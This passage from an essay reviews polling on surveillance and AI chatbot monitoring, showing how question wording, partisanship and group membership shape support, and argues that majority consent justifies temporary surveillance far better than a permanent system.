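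People answer differently when a question mentions violence. El Shennawy's *The vast majority of you think AI chatbot firms should report* (2026) reports that 77 per cent of respondents to a survey by The Logic, a Canadian business publication, wanted companies to report suspected violence. The respondents were subscribers who chose to take part, so they don't represent the country. But *Canadians' Perspectives on Governing AI Chatbots* (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, 2026) found that 79 per cent of Canadians were concerned about chatbots violating their privacy.

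Americans worry about misuse, but pollsters have mostly asked them about controlling developers. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026) found that 52 per cent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent about AI agents acting on their own. It also found that 86 per cent supported independent safety standards. Support for those standards is not evidence of support for monitoring users, because someone can want strict testing of AI models and still object to anyone reading their chats.

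Evidence on people's willingness to accept identity checks is indirect. Narcity's *Most want social media, chatbot ban for kids* reports that 69 per cent of Canadians in a Leger poll supported age restrictions on chatbots. In the United States, YouGov's *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* found that 64 per cent would require pornography sites to check users' government ID. Again, people were less compliant in practice than in polls. When Britain began enforcing age checks on such sites in July 2025, apps that hide a user's location topped the download charts.

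### How the question changes the answer

YouGov's *Privacy and Govt. Surveillance* (2025) asked 1,131 American citizens several versions of nearly the same question.

| Question | Share agreeing |
|---|---|
| Is collecting and analysing Americans' phone and internet data justified to fight terrorism and crime? | 24% |
| Would you give up more privacy if it resulted in less crime and terrorism? | 42% |
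| May the government monitor the online activity of US citizens? | 28% |
| ... of political activists? | 46% |
| ... of suspected terrorists? | 84% |
| May it always monitor citizens' text messages? | 5% |
| May it do so only while investigating the person for a crime? | 64% |

The second question assumes that giving up privacy will work, which is disputed, and it gets nearly twice the support of the first. The last two rows show that most people distinguish mass from targeted surveillance as lawyers do. More people accepted monitoring of political activists than of US citizens, although most American activists are citizens. People seem more willing to accept surveillance when they imagine it applied to someone else.

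Wording mattered just as much in April and May 2002, when Gallup reported that 78 per cent of Americans were willing to give up "certain freedoms". Respondents could take that phrase to mean the freedoms they would miss least.

Few surveys tell people how a surveillance system could affect them personally. YouGov came close by asking whether people would hand over their phone and computer if the government wrongly suspected them of a crime, and 46 per cent said yes. A better survey would follow the app experiments and present systems that differ in the yearly risk of a catastrophic attack, the respondent's own chance of having an officer read their messages, who holds the data and when the system ends. In the earlier example of 300 plotters, the chance of having messages read was one in a thousand for each pass through the population. Even then, the answers would need careful interpretation,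 because people find it hard to tell a risk of one in a thousand from one in a million and often give much the same answer to both.

National averages also hide the views of the people most likely to come under suspicion. Muslims are about 1 per cent of American adults, so a national poll of 1,000 people includes about ten of them, far too few to show what they think about counterterrorism. Polls can compare larger groups. In the 2001 survey, African Americans gave pro-liberty answers 67 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for white respondents. African Americans were also less supportive of giving the government more surveillance power, according to *Democracy and Homeland Security*.

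That gap did not appear on every question in 2025. When YouGov asked whether collecting Americans' data was justified, 26 per cent of Black respondents and 24 per cent of white respondents said yes. However, 56 per cent of Black respondents were very concerned about their privacy online, compared with 36 per cent of white respondents. The poll included only 142 Black respondents, too few to show whether the earlier gap has closed.

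### Surveillance without a shock

The polls fit Bostrom's second prediction, that the will for mass surveillance may never develop without a disaster. With no recent attack on the scale of September 11, only 24 per cent of Americans in 2025 thought that collecting everyone's data was justified. Distrust is likely to keep that number low. Quinnipiac found that 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and The Next Web (2026) reports a Pew finding that 67 per cent had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI.

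Monitoring has spread anyway, which supports Bostrom's idea of a gradual drift. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 49 per cent of American adults use chatbots, up from 33 per cent in 2024, when Pew asked a slightly different question. The largest providers scan their users' conversations. CyberInsider reports a survey in which only 25 per cent of respondents knew that courts or the police could obtain chatbot records. DuckDuckGo commissioned the survey and sells privacy products, so it has an interest in the result, but the finding is plausible. Using a chatbot is therefore poor evidence that someone consents to being monitored.

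### Whether a majority can approve a permanent system

There is a strong democratic case for letting a majority impose surveillance. Refusing monitoring puts others at risk, because an unmonitored attacker could release a pathogen that kills people who had accepted monitoring. Societies already let majorities impose quarantine and airport searches for similar reasons. If voters understood a catastrophic risk and chose surveillance through fair elections, letting a minority veto that choice would also need a justification.

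This case is weaker for a permanent system. The Gallup figures moved by 14 points in eight months, so a system approved by one vote and kept for decades would soon outlast its majority support. Approval also depends on who is in power. Between 2006, under President Bush, and 2013, under President Obama, the share of Republicans who found NSA surveillance acceptable fell from 75 to 52 per cent in Pew's polls, while the share of Democrats rose from 37 to 64. In YouGov's 2025 poll, under President Trump, 36 per cent of Republicans and 21 per cent of Democrats thought that collecting Americans' data was justified. Many people seem to base their approval on trust in the current government, but a permanent system would also be used by governments they distrust.

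Surveillance may take away people's freedom to organise against it, and without that freedom a majority cannot renew its consent. In YouGov's poll, 71 per cent were at least somewhat concerned that the government could use surveillance powers against political opponents or dissent. Majority support therefore justifies a temporary system much better than a permanent one, and the justification is stronger still if the people watched most closely also have a say.

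Governments have withdrawn some crisis powers and kept others. England and Wales closed their contact-tracing app in 2023. Singapore stopped requiring its own app the same year and deleted the data, except for records used in a murder case. Counterterrorism powers have lasted longer. In 2006, Congress made permanent 14 of the 16 provisions of the 2001 Patriot Act that were due to expire. Britain passed a law with "Temporary Provisions" in its title after the Birmingham pub bombings of 1974, kept it in force for a quarter of a century and then replaced it with a permanent one. France ended its two-year state of emergency in 2017 only after writing versions of several emergency powers into ordinary law.

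One explanation is that the apps needed millions of people to keep using them, while wiretaps need the cooperation of only a few companies. Another is that the emergency phase of the pandemic visibly ended, and nobody can announce the end of terrorism. A system to prevent AI-enabled attacks would resemble the counterterrorism laws in both respects. It would have to work on people who did not cooperate, and the threat would have no clear end, because dangerous methods would stay known once discovered. If voters accepted such a system after a disaster, their legislature would probably find it hard to give up.
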